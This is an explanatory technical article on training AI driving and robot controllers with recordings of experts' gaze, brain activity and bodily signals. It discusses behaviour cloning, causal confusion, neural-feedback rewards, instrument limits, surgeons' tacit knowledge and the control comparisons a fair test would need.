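# Training AI controllers on measurements of expert cognition: gaze, bodily signals and brain activity

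## Learning from experts' actions, and the signals that can be recorded beside them

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. The recordings usually include what the performer could observe, such as the view through a windscreen, and what the performer did, such as how far they turned the steering wheel. Some research groups also measure the performer's eyes, body or brain during the task. They hope these signals carry information about the expert's judgement (how they assess a situation) or values (how they rank outcomes) that the actions leave out. Driving, surgery and piloting are natural places to try this, because experts in these fields often act faster than they could explain.

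### Racing drivers with electrodes

In *Neurobehavioural signatures in race car driving*, Rito Lima, Haar and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London fitted sensors to Lucas di Grassi, a champion of the electric racing series Formula E, and had him drive a sports car round the *Top Gear* test track in Surrey. He wore a cap of 32 electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, along with eye-tracking glasses and motion sensors on his hands and feet. The road was wet, visibility was low and the car's driver-assistance systems were off. He averaged 120 km/h over a 2.82 km lap with 12 curves.

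The occasion was a promotional video for Roborace, a competition for driverless racing cars. According to Imperial College London's *Brain waves of Formula E world champion measured*, Aldo Faisal, who led the research, hoped the work would improve self-driving cars by giving them a skilled driver's abilities.

In the hardest bend, Di Grassi's alpha and beta brain waves (8 to 30 cycles a second) were stronger than on the straights, and his slower delta waves were weaker. Over the part of the brain that controls the hand, alpha and beta activity preceded his hand movements by about 100 milliseconds. His eyes followed the tangent point of each curve, the spot where the line of sight just touches the edge of the bend. Earlier research had found the same habit in ordinary drivers, so it does not distinguish a champion from them. With data from only one driver and no novice for comparison, the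 brain patterns cannot be linked to expertise either.

EEG electrodes also pick up muscle activity and head movement, which is a serious concern in a car that is cornering hard. Rito Lima and colleagues respond that the EEG changes came before the hand movements and predicted them, whereas a movement artefact would come after. This rules out artefacts caused by the hand movements themselves, but a driver's neck and shoulders may tense before the hands turn the wheel, and that muscle activity would also show up early. The researchers did not train a car on data from these laps. They propose doing so as a next step, modelled on their group's earlier work with drivers' gaze in a simulator.

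Chris Gerdes's laboratory at Stanford University had tried something similar several years before. It had built Shelley, a driverless Audi that could lap a three-mile circuit in under two and a half minutes, according to *Shelley, Stanford's robotic racecar, hits the track* (Carey, 2012). The best human drivers were still a few seconds faster. Shelley computed the fastest line and made corrections to return to it, while a person, driving more by feel, might let the car swing wide in one turn to be better placed for the next.

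To study the brain activity of such a driver, the laboratory put electrodes on John Morton, a former professional and Le Mans class champion, and had him drive a 1960 Porsche round the Laguna Seca circuit. In a public talk, *The future race car*, Gerdes (2012) used the ratio of theta to alpha waves as an index of mental workload, since theta waves accompany active processing and alpha waves accompany rest. The index spiked at the Corkscrew, a blind turn where the road drops three storeys. It stayed flat at turn three, where the rear of the car slid out and Morton caught it with a dramatic steering correction. Gerdes concluded that the correction was reflexive, but called the analysis preliminary. Even if he is right, a programmer could probably do little with the finding. The flat index suggests that the correction took little deliberate thought, but the laboratory already had a steering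 record showing how far and how fast to turn the wheel.

For a race meeting that August, the group planned to add heart-rate and temperature sensors on two professional drivers. By 2015 it aimed to combine drivers' physiological data with the car's own and "reverse engineer driving algorithms", according to the abstract for AAAS's *Scanning Brains and Driving Autonomous Cars at 120 MPH* (2015). The research that followed was mostly on people. The publication list on Stanford Dynamic Design Lab's *Investigating Driver Brain Activity, Behavior, and Performance* includes studies of drivers' mental load and of how they adapt to altered steering, plus a 2018 thesis by John Kegelman on learning from professional racers. No title on the list describes a car trained on brain recordings.

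### Copying actions

Any such signal has to improve on methods that need no sensors on the performer at all. The rule by which a system chooses an action from what it observes is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network, and a policy that steers a machine is a controller. The simplest way to obtain one from recordings is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: given a recorded situation, predict what the demonstrator did. Training minimises the loss

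L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th of N recorded situations, aᵢ is the action the demonstrator took in it, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the policy π assigns to that action. If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, the loss at that moment is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a common version of the rule comes down to minimising the squared difference between the network's angle and the driver's.

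The formula contains only situations and actions, not which part of the scene the driver was responding to. A network can therefore lower its loss by relying on a feature that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it, a fault known as causal confusion.

Another well-known weakness of cloning is that the recordings cover only situations the demonstrator got into. Once the policy is in control, a small error takes it into a slightly different situation, where it has had fewer examples to learn from and makes more errors. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

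One remedy is an algorithm named DAgger, in which the policy acts and the expert supplies the right action for each situation that results. In the standard analysis, the cloned policy's shortfall against the expert can grow with the square of the number of decisions in a task, while DAgger's grows only in proportion to that number, provided that single mistakes are recoverable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic loss above also keeps the growth proportional when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the policy uses one set of parameters throughout the task.

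That result makes plain cloning a stronger alternative to methods that use brain and gaze signals than its reputation suggests. But the result depends on the assumption that the network can represent the expert's policy. A racing driver feels through the seat when the rear tyres lose grip. A network that receives only camera images may be unable to represent a policy that depends on that feeling, however many laps it is trained on.

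### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. The policy acts, receives a number called the reward after each step, and changes to collect more reward over time. It maximises the expected value of rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Designing the reward is the hard part. If a car is rewarded only when it reaches its destination, it may wander for a very long time before it learns anything.

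Reward shaping adds extra reward to guide the learner along the way. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, give an example in which the extra part comes from brains. Their simulated car receives, at each step,

reward = −(predicted brain response) + collision term + idling term + following-distance term

The last three terms are conventional. For the first, a network estimates from the road scene the probability that a human driver's EEG would show a strong event-related potential, the deflection that follows an event at a fixed delay. Because the term has a minus sign, scenes likely to provoke this response reduce the car's reward. Adding such a term can also change which behaviour scores best. A car that refused to enter traffic would meet few alarming scenes, and the idling term discourages that behaviour.

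Another way to get a reward is to learn it from people's choices. Annotators watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to assign each clip a score R that accounts for the choices. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), so if A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. The policy then trains on those scores. Developers of large language models rely on this method, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhuang and colleagues use EEG instead because they consider ranking clips slow and indirect. However, a brain response has to be interpreted before it can be treated as a judgement, whereas a person's choice of clip already is one.

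### What the instruments measure

*The present and future use of functional near‐infrared spectroscopy* (Pinti, Tachtsidis and colleagues, 2018) and *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2025) compare the main ways of recording brain activity. *Evaluation of the Wearable Eye Tracker Pupil Labs Neon* (Alecka, Serpa and colleagues, 2026) compares two eye trackers. Typical figures follow.

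| Instrument | What it physically measures | Resolution in time | Resolution in space | Delay | Use while driving, flying or operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-tracking glasses | Direction of gaze, from infrared video of the eyes | 120–200 readings a second | Error of 1–2° | Almost none | Yes |
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp from many neurons firing together | 250 to over 1,000 readings a second | 5–9 cm | Almost none for the voltage; 300–500 ms for the P3, a response to surprising events | Yes, though movement, muscles and sweat add noise |
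| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface, from light shone through the skull | 5–10 readings a second | 2–3 cm, to a depth of about 2 cm | Peak after about 5 s | Yes |
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Blood oxygen throughout the brain, from its magnetic effect | One image every 2–3 s | About 3 mm | Peak after about 5 s | No; the person lies still in a scanner |
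| Electrodes inside the skull | Voltage on or within the brain | 500–1,000 readings a second | A few millimetres | Almost none | No; surgical patients only |
| Heart sensor | Electrical or optical trace of each beat | One interval per beat | None | Up to several seconds | Yes |
| Skin sensor | Electrical conductance, which rises with sweating | Several readings a second | None | Roughly 1–3 s | Yes, though gripping disturbs a sensor on the hand |
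| Muscle sensor | Voltage from contracting muscle fibres | About 1,000 readings a second | One muscle or group | Almost none; slightly ahead of the movement | Yes |

The blood-based methods are slow because they measure the extra oxygenated blood that active neurons draw, which takes seconds to arrive. On di Grassi's lap the curves came on average 235 metres apart, or about seven seconds at his mean speed. An fNIRS response to one curve would peak after five seconds and, by Pinti and colleagues' figures, would not settle until about sixteen, by which time he would have reached two more curves. The P3 arrives within half a second, during which he would travel less than 17 metres. For a task with sudden events, that difference strongly favours EEG, even though head movement disrupts fNIRS less.

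Gaze is mostly easy to record. Many trackers shine infrared light at the eye and follow the line between the centre of the pupil and the reflection on the cornea, which shifts when the eye turns but barely changes when the head moves a little. The glasses that Alecka and colleagues tested, which estimate gaze with a neural network instead, had a mean error of 1.41° with the wearer's head on a chin rest. At 50 metres, that is about 1.2 metres, so the glasses could record a look at a cyclist as a look at the parked car beside them. Some devices are less accurate before correction. *How robust are wearable eye trackers* reports vertical offsets between −5.6° and 9.8° for one model. No eye tracker detects covert attention, which is attending to something without pointing the eyes at it.

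Electrodes inside the skull give the cleanest signal, but implanting them requires surgery that a healthy pilot has no medical reason to undergo. *A scalable platform for acquisition of high-fidelity human intracranial EEG* explains that, because the surgery is risky, the recordings come mainly from people with drug-resistant epilepsy.

Even a good recording can be hard to interpret. In an interview for The Stanford Daily's *Self-driving cars that drive like real drivers* (2015), Gerdes compared scalp EEG to standing outside a football stadium and working out the game from the noise of the crowd. A given pattern might reflect the turn, a plan to overtake or something unrelated to driving, such as last night's dinner. Researchers deal with this by training a decoder, a model that learns from labelled recordings to turn the raw signal into a category such as "error noticed". The decoder's accuracy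 is limited by the quality of its labels, and it may not work on another person. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) argues for training large models on brain data but concedes that such data are noisy and differ from person to person.

### Whose signals

In the theory of imitation learning, an "expert" is whoever supplies the data, and Foster and colleagues state that their expert need not be any good. The word has to mean more in claims about transferring expertise. Di Grassi and Morton, who have long professional records, are experts in this fuller sense. The 20 people whose EEG Zhuang and colleagues analysed were not. They drove in a virtual-reality simulator and had held a licence for just under five years on average. Their brain responses are not evidence of what a master driver knows, though they may well reveal what alarms an ordinary driver, which could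 be useful to a car.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded fNIRS from 25 young adults in two conditions. In the passive condition, participants watched a program land a spacecraft, steer a cartoon bird between pipes or move a block with a robot arm. The program performed well at first, then started choosing bad actions at a random point. In the active condition, participants took the controls themselves.

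Demonstrators and observers produce different training data. A demonstrator's signals are recorded while they act, so the signals contain movement noise and cover only the situations that person got into. An observer can sit still and react to the machine's mistakes, including ones no competent person would make. Distribution shift takes a cloned policy into the situations that follow such mistakes, where it has little training data. But while an observer's reaction shows that something looked wrong, it may reveal little about what to do instead. Whether the reaction reflects any expertise also depends on who is watching, and a passive task makes it tempting to recruit whoever is available.

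Even within one role, equipment affects where people look. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that people demonstrating a task to a robot visually checked the controls more when the device was awkward to use. A policy trained on that gaze could learn the demonstrator's trouble with the device along with the skill.

### Three ways into training

Once there is a usable signal, it can enter training as a guide to what the policy attends to. Gaze is the obvious candidate. The bluntest method is a mask: Rito Lima and colleagues describe how their group trained one network to predict where drivers in a simulator would look, blanked out the rest of the picture, and trained a driving policy on what remained. A gentler method, attention regularisation, leaves the picture whole and adds a term to the cloning loss,

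L = L(π) + λ · D(human gaze, model attention)

where D measures how far the model's internal attention lies from the places the person looked at, and λ sets how much that matters. The policy still learns the demonstrator's actions; gaze only narrows down the features from which it may learn them. Hiding the roadside makes a picture simpler whoever's eyes supplied the mask, so a fair test needs a control comparison, a training run that replaces the human signal with something cheaper or meaningless.

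A signal can instead serve as a reward, as in the formula from Zhuang and colleagues. This changes the policy's training objective. Much of this research uses error-related potentials, EEG responses that appear when a person notices a mistake. Some systems need a person to wear the electrode cap throughout training. Others, like that of Zhuang and colleagues, record people once and train a network to predict their responses. This scales far better, but the predictor's errors are then treated as human reactions.

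The remaining route uses brain activity as a target for the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside a network that stand for what it has taken in. An added term in the training loss rewards the network when scenes that evoke similar brain activity also produce similar activity in the model. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) list this among their proposals in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, in the hope that models whose representations resemble ours will learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar situations. This route places the highest demands on the recording instruments, because the signal has to distinguish many situations from one another, whereas a reward only has to distinguish good from bad. The recordings with the finest spatial detail come from scanners and surgical wards, so the person supplying the target will rarely be an expert at work.

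## The case for recording more than actions, premise by premise

Whichever way a signal enters training, the case for recording it depends on the same chain of claims:

1. Recorded actions leave open which features of the scene the expert used.
2. Experts cannot fully state what they know, so asking them does not fill the gap.
3. Some bodily or neural signal carries part of what is missing.
4. A decoder can extract that part reliably enough to train on.
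5. Training on it changes how the policy behaves in new situations.

All five premises have to hold, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another. For example, a decoder may work well in the laboratory without improving the driving of a controller trained on its output.

### What actions leave open

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical driving policies trained to imitate recorded human driving. One receives a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the second policy drives well despite having less information, but the first fails because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after braking.

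For example, suppose 1,000 recorded frames contain ten stops for pedestrians, each 30 frames long. The rules "brake when the dashboard light is on" and "brake when someone is in the road" fit 990 of the frames equally well. The dashboard rule fails only in the first frame of each stop, when the driver has pressed the pedal but the image still shows the light off. If each rule assigns probability 0.9 to the action it predicts, the cloning loss is about 0.105 for the pedestrian rule and 0.127 for the dashboard rule. Drivers also brake for red lights and sharp bends, where the dashboard light predicts the braking and pedestrians do not, and ten such frames would cancel the pedestrian rule's small advantage.

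If gaze is also recorded and the driver watches the pedestrian throughout each stop, it provides evidence in 300 frames instead of ten. In the attention-regularisation formula, D is 1 when the model attends to the dashboard while the driver looks at the pedestrian, and 0 otherwise. With λ set to 0.5, the light rule's loss rises to about 0.277, while the pedestrian rule's stays at 0.105. The researcher's choice of λ changes the size of the gap, but the driver's gaze determines which rule has the higher loss.

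De Haan and colleagues tested the problem with synthetic demonstrations of simple control tasks and Atari games. In one version, the policy also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. Policies without this information approached the expert's score as demonstrations accumulated, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that received the symbol predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this tendency to repeat the last action the copycat problem. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in a realistic driving game, where a policy that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but drove about half as far and collided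 nearly twice as often.

The fault persists in newer models. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists recent cases among vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on pretrained models of images and text. Some tie their movements to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

Actions leave the expert's reasons open, but several remedies work without an eye tracker or any other human signal. De Haan and colleagues train a policy that can run with any subset of features switched off, then test different subsets and favour the features that earn the most reward. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the system's starting state to find features that the policy should ignore. Guo and colleagues removed one misleading input from a module that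 corrects a robot's movements, which fixed the problem in their case.

However, Guo and colleagues also point out that nobody has shown that any of the earlier special-purpose fixes transfer from one case to another. Gaze looks promising here because the driver's eyes might pick out the right feature whatever the misleading one is. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) build a training method on that assumption, though they acknowledge that distractions can also draw an expert's gaze.

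### What experts leave out when they explain

Experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they use without being able to put it into words. Asking them to explain their work would be simpler than recording them, but it would miss this knowledge. Researchers in surgical education have measured how much experienced surgeons leave out when they teach.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior residents. The surgeons' department considered all three outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An investigator then reviewed the film, questioned each surgeon closely using a method called cognitive task analysis, and turned the answers into checklists. While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned only 43%, 25% and 38% of the decision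 points, such as how hard to push without causing harm, and had explained how to carry out 50%, 30% and 26% of the steps.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. This time the researchers recruited three more surgeons to help build the reference list. The three who taught the procedure left out, on average, 73% of the decision steps, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 51% of the actions. The list had only five decision steps, so they missed between three and four on average. With prompting, the experts described 66% of all steps, up from 44%. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, note that research in other fields has also found that experts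 omit their judgements and decisions.

Three surgeons per study is very few, but a bigger problem is that these percentages exclude knowledge no surgeon can put into words. The checklists came from interviews, so at least one surgeon could state each item when asked the right question. The studies therefore show that experts leave out a great deal when they talk unprompted, but do not show that they are unable to say it. The extent of the knowledge that no surgeon can state is unknown.

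Good interviewing is thus a serious alternative to sensors. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis took about 30 hours, and it produced a written list of decisions that an engineer could turn into labels. But an interview can't easily supply a measurement for each moment of a performance.

An expert's actions can also reflect knowledge that the expert's account leaves out. A surgeon who can't say how hard to push still pushes with a particular force, which a sensor on the instrument would record and a controller trained by cloning could learn. The surgeons' omissions are therefore a much stronger argument against relying on experts' descriptions than against copying their actions.

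### What the signal has to add

Let S be the recorded situation, A the action the expert took, J the judgement behind it and Z the signal. Z carries something that the ordinary recording lacks only if

I(J; Z | S, A) > 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, H(J | S, A) − H(J | S, A, Z). It is the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about J for someone who already knows S and A. H is uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

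Suppose a driver eases off the accelerator before a bend where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, and the recorded action makes it equally likely that the driver is slowing for the bend or for the pedestrian. That is one bit of uncertainty. If drivers look mainly at the pedestrian 80% of the time when slowing for the pedestrian, and 20% of the time when slowing for the bend, recording gaze reduces the uncertainty by 0.28 bits, to 0.72. Gaze adds nothing if drivers look mainly at the pedestrian equally often in both cases. It also adds nothing if the action already shows why the driver slowed, even when gaze is strongly correlated with the reason.

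Impressive decoding results can fail this test. Di Grassi's brain waves predicted his hand movements, but the motion sensors had recorded those movements anyway. To show that EEG adds information, researchers would have to use it to distinguish between two laps with the same view and the same steering.

Donoso makes the looser claim that brain recordings could include elements of cognition that observable actions leave out, because those actions are a projection of brain activity. This hypothesis is very likely true as stated, since a recording may also reflect hunger or boredom. To be useful for training a controller, the additional content has to concern the expert's judgement and can't already be evident from the scene.

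Systems that record people once and then predict their reactions have a further limitation. The trained predictor computes its output from the scene S alone, so given S, that output adds no information about J. In Zhuang and colleagues' system, for example, the predicted brain response that the car receives contains no information about that moment beyond what is in the road image. Any benefit has to come from what the predictor learned from the original recordings about which kinds of scene matter.

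### Reading the signal

Tacit knowledge makes decoders harder to build, because experts who can't state their judgements can't use them to label training examples. Researchers can avoid this problem by using events they control, such as an error programmed into the machine or a simulated pedestrian stepping into the road. The decoder then learns to recognise a category the researchers had already named. This may be useful, but a program with access to the simulator could often have supplied the same label.

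How accurate a decoder has to be depends on its use. Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 80% of mistakes and 80% of ordinary moments, and that mistakes occur in 5% of moments. In 1,000 moments it flags 40 of the 50 mistakes and 190 of the 950 ordinary moments, so only about one flag in six is correct. A car that stopped at every flag would be unusable, but the same decoder might still work as a training reward. It penalises 80% of mistakes and 20% of everything else, so over many trials a policy that makes fewer mistakes collects fewer penalties. Averaging over trials reduces the effect of random errors but not systematic ones. If the decoder is really responding to the driver's head turns at junctions, the policy will learn to avoid junctions.

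Gaze needs less interpretation, but the data still contain errors. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze of 20 people as they operated robot arms while watching the view from one of the robot's cameras on a screen. The robot's policy uses several cameras at once, so software had to work out where each gaze point would fall in the other views. In a check on five tasks, it succeeded for 71% of right-wrist views and 79% of left-wrist views. When it failed, it used the centre of the image. Training on these imperfect targets still improved the robot's success rate, which suggests that gaze, at least, can be reliable enough to train on.

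### Behaviour in new situations

Pani and colleagues also tested policies in altered scenes, which had moved objects, different-looking surroundings or new distractors. They trained policies on the same demonstrations with and without gaze, then ran each on 18 tasks, with 50 trials in familiar scenes and 50 in altered ones per task. Gaze training raised average success from 55.8% to 66.8% in familiar scenes and from 40.3% to 50.3% in altered ones.

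The policy clearly behaves differently in new scenes, but gaze improved its performance no more there than in familiar scenes. Each policy scored about 16 percentage points lower when the scene changed. Gaze therefore made the robot better at the tasks in general, but not noticeably less sensitive to change.

Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, tested causal confusion more directly. They displayed the player's previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done, in 20 Atari games. Average scores fell by 47.8% for plain cloning and by 34.0% for cloning with a loss term based on gaze, so using gaze reduced the drop by a little under a third.

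Training on gaze can also make a robot's policy worse. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, gaze from natural demonstrations improved the policy, and its performance held up particularly well in unfamiliar conditions. Gaze recorded while people demonstrated with other devices sometimes left the policy worse than using no gaze. One possible reason is that people using those devices spent time watching the robot's hand, whose position the policy already received from sensors.

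In these experiments, the task was to find the right cup or follow the right ball. The results support the idea that gaze can direct a policy to relevant objects, but they don't show how an expert weighs one risk against another.

### If demonstrations were unlimited

A deeper objection is that actions alone may be enough to learn from, even if gaze and brain signals were perfectly clear. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, point out that cloning recovers the expert's behaviour if the policy observes every relevant variable, the recordings cover every situation and the data are unlimited. The policy would then learn the pedestrian rule rather than the dashboard-light rule, however rarely the two disagreed, because training would eventually pick up the small difference in loss.

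Foster and colleagues give a version for finite data. If one of the candidate policies is the expert's own, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure from 0 to 2 of how far the cloned policy's complete runs differ in distribution from the expert's, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrated runs. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.34 after 100 runs and 0.0034 after 10,000.

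Once the policy reproduces the expert's action probabilities, a signal cannot improve the imitation further, even if it reveals a great deal about the expert's judgement. The policy already reflects everything in that judgement that affected the actions.

Spencer and colleagues use this reasoning to dispute the term causal confusion. The policy in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe the previous action, so there was no hidden variable. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to limited data or to policies too simple to represent the expert, and say distribution shift made the failures worse. If the problem is a shortage of data, collecting more demonstrations may be an alternative to buying eye-tracking equipment.

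They accept one exception, when the expert responds to something the recording omits, as a racing driver does on feeling the rear tyres slip. A muscle or skin sensor might pick up a trace of the driver's reaction, but an accelerometer in the car would record the slip itself, and the car could also carry that accelerometer when driving alone.

Even when the policy has the same observations as the expert, a signal could still help in three ways. The most obvious is by making up for limited data. Emergencies are rare, and a pilot may fly for years without recording one. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) describes a theory of learning from information that is available only during training. Under certain conditions, such information can make a learner's error shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Cutting the error tenfold then takes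 ten times the data instead of a hundred times.

That speed-up may not be available to a cloned controller, though. Foster and colleagues' bound on the shortfall already shrinks as 1/n when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. It shrinks more slowly, at roughly 1/√n, when the expert's actions vary, which leaves more room for an extra signal to help. In Saran and colleagues' Atari experiments, the gaze loss improved average scores by 95% with 15 minutes of demonstrations and still by 86% with 300 minutes, so copying actions alone may need far more data before it suffices.

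A signal could also help in situations that no demonstration covers. The recorded actions may fit several rules equally well, and gaze could help identify the one that still works in those situations. Finally, a signal could help a policy surpass its demonstrator. Cloning copies a driver's mistakes, such as braking late, but the driver's brain response to a mistake might be usable as a penalty. However, many different rewards can fit the same reactions.

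### What a fair test would compare

A rise in performance after adding human data does not by itself show that the content of the data helped. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested two methods that train models to answer questions about pictures using the regions people had found important. The methods raised accuracy on a difficult test from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. With irrelevant regions instead, accuracy was 48.0% and 49.2%, and random regions worked just as well. The human data had contributed almost nothing to the gain, which came from the extra training disrupting the model's reliance on the wording of the question.

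To rule this out, researchers can run the following control comparisons and keep the rest of the training as similar as possible.

| What the control policy receives | What an equally good result would mean |
|---|---|
| The same demonstrations, without the signal | The signal made no difference |
| The signal, shuffled in time | The person's reactions to particular events did not matter |
| A generic substitute, such as a centre-of-image prior, an object detector or a hand-written hazard label | Software could provide the same guidance |
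| A novice's signal | The benefit did not depend on expertise |
| Extra demonstrations of equal cost | The money would be as well spent on more copying |

Pani and colleagues tested several substitutes for the operators' gaze on six of their tasks. The average success rate was 59.5% without gaze. It fell to 49.5% when the training target spread attention evenly over the image and to 55.5% when the target concentrated it on the centre, so shaping the model's attention was not enough to help. A ready-made model that predicts where people look raised the rate to 67.2%, and the operators' real gaze raised it to 73.5%. The prediction model achieved more than half of the gain without any new eye tracking, although such models are themselves trained on recorded gaze.

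A fair test of gaze also has to keep the network the same size. Saran and colleagues took an earlier method that feeds gaze through an additional pathway in the network and gave that pathway the ordinary image instead. Scores still improved over plain cloning, so part of the method's apparent benefit came from the larger network. They also replaced gaze in their own method with a map of what was moving on the screen, which helped, but less than gaze did.

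Stronger substitutes for eye tracking keep appearing. *ActGaze* (2026) learns where a robot should attend from counterfactual changes to the camera image. It succeeded 92.5% of the time on two precise assembly tasks, compared with 37.5% without that source of training. Eye tracking for similar work should have to beat such a method as well as plain cloning.

Drivers look near the middle of the road much of the time, so shuffled gaze still works as a rough centre-of-image prior, which is a reason to run both controls. Heart rate changes slowly, so shuffling it frame by frame would turn it into obvious noise. Shifting the whole recording by several minutes keeps its natural rhythm while breaking the link with events.

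For a claim about expertise, the most important comparison is with a novice's signal. A cleaner design than training one policy on a champion's laps and another on a beginner's would show the champion's laps to other professionals and to beginners and record both groups' gaze. Two policies would then be trained on the champion's actions, one with the professionals' gaze and one with the beginners', so that the gaze would differ but the driving would not. Controlling for the extra time that recording takes is simpler. If fitting and calibrating an EEG cap takes 40 minutes, the policy trained without EEG should get another 40 minutes of the same expert's driving.

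## What gaze shows about expert skill, and what it misses

Training one policy on experts' gaze and another on novices' can reveal an effect of expertise only if the two groups look at different things. Researchers have compared the two groups' eye movements in driving, surgery and flying. Some have taught novices to look where experts look, which is the closest human counterpart to training a machine on gaze.

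### Fixations, saccades and scan paths

The eyes move in jumps called saccades and take in detail during the pauses between them, called fixations. Software needs a rule for what counts as a fixation. *Gaze training enhances laparoscopic technical skill acquisition and multi-tasking performance* (Wilson, Vine and colleagues, 2011) counted any gaze that stayed within 1° for at least 120 milliseconds. Dwell time is the total time the fixations spend in one area, such as an altimeter. A scan path is the order in which the eyes visit the areas, and it can differ greatly between two pilots with identical dwell times.

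A common measure of how unpredictable a scan path is, transition entropy, is

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j | i) log₂ p(j | i)

where p(i) is the share of looks that fall on area i and p(j | i) is the probability that the next look goes to area j. A pilot who only ever alternates between two dials has an entropy of zero. If every look is equally likely to lead to any of four other dials, the entropy is two bits.

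*Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* (Brams, Hooge and colleagues, 2018) describes three theories of why experts' gaze should differ. Experts may take in information faster, which predicts shorter fixations. They may be better at ignoring what doesn't matter, which predicts more and longer fixations on what does. Or they may see more out of the corner of the eye, which predicts larger jumps between fixations and reaching the important spot sooner. A meta-analysis cited in the paper found support for all three. Having all three theories available is a weakness, because researchers can attribute either longer or shorter fixations to expertise once they have the results.

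### Drivers

Ordinary drivers watch the tangent point of a bend, just as di Grassi did. In 1994 Michael Land and David Lee reported that drivers on a winding road look for it a second or two before they reach the bend, and keep returning to it as they go round. On straight, quiet roads, drivers mostly look where the car will be in the next few seconds, according to *A Link Between Attentional Function, Effective Eye Movements, and Driving Ability*.

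Experience seems to matter more for how far drivers look to either side. The same paper cites several studies in which experienced drivers scanned more widely than novices, and one in which police drivers scanned more widely than ordinary drivers of the same age and experience. The police result is more informative because it separates training from years of driving. Wide scanning could help a driver notice someone about to step off the pavement.

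The difference doesn't always appear, though. *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers’ Visual and Driving Behaviors* studied near-collisions with a vehicle ahead and found that experience had no significant effect on the spread of drivers' gaze or their number of fixations. *Influence of Driving Experience on Visual Search, Attentional Cue Utilization* also found no significant difference, but it used a simple laboratory search task with no road to watch. The road may explain some of the disagreement. *Utilization of Drivers’ Dynamic Visual Characteristics to Find the Appropriate Information Quantity* found that, on straight grassland highways, the effect of experience on how widely drivers scanned depended on how much information the signs and other roadside equipment presented.

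### Surgeons

In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon works through small incisions and watches the instruments on a screen, so gaze is fairly easy to relate to the task. Law and colleagues reported in 2004 that novices in a virtual laparoscopic task tended to follow the tip of the tool, while experts kept their eyes on the target. Wilson and colleagues found the same pattern in their earlier simulator studies and call the experts' habit target locking. Their explanation is that experienced surgeons have learned how hand movements translate into tool movements, so they rarely need to check where the tool is. If so, target locking is mainly a sign of good hand-eye coordination and reveals little about how a surgeon decides what to cut.

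*Eye-tracking in surgery*, a review of 80 studies, concludes that measures such as dwell time and the number and length of fixations can be used to distinguish novices from experts. But a gaze pattern that marks expertise in one operation may not do so in another. Gupta, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze Characteristics Using a Three-Dimensional Heads-Up Display During Cataract Surgery*, recorded 25 eye surgeons, five at each of five career stages, operating on a model eye. The most junior group had longer fixations than the most senior, and also longer saccades, the opposite of what the theory about peripheral vision predicts.

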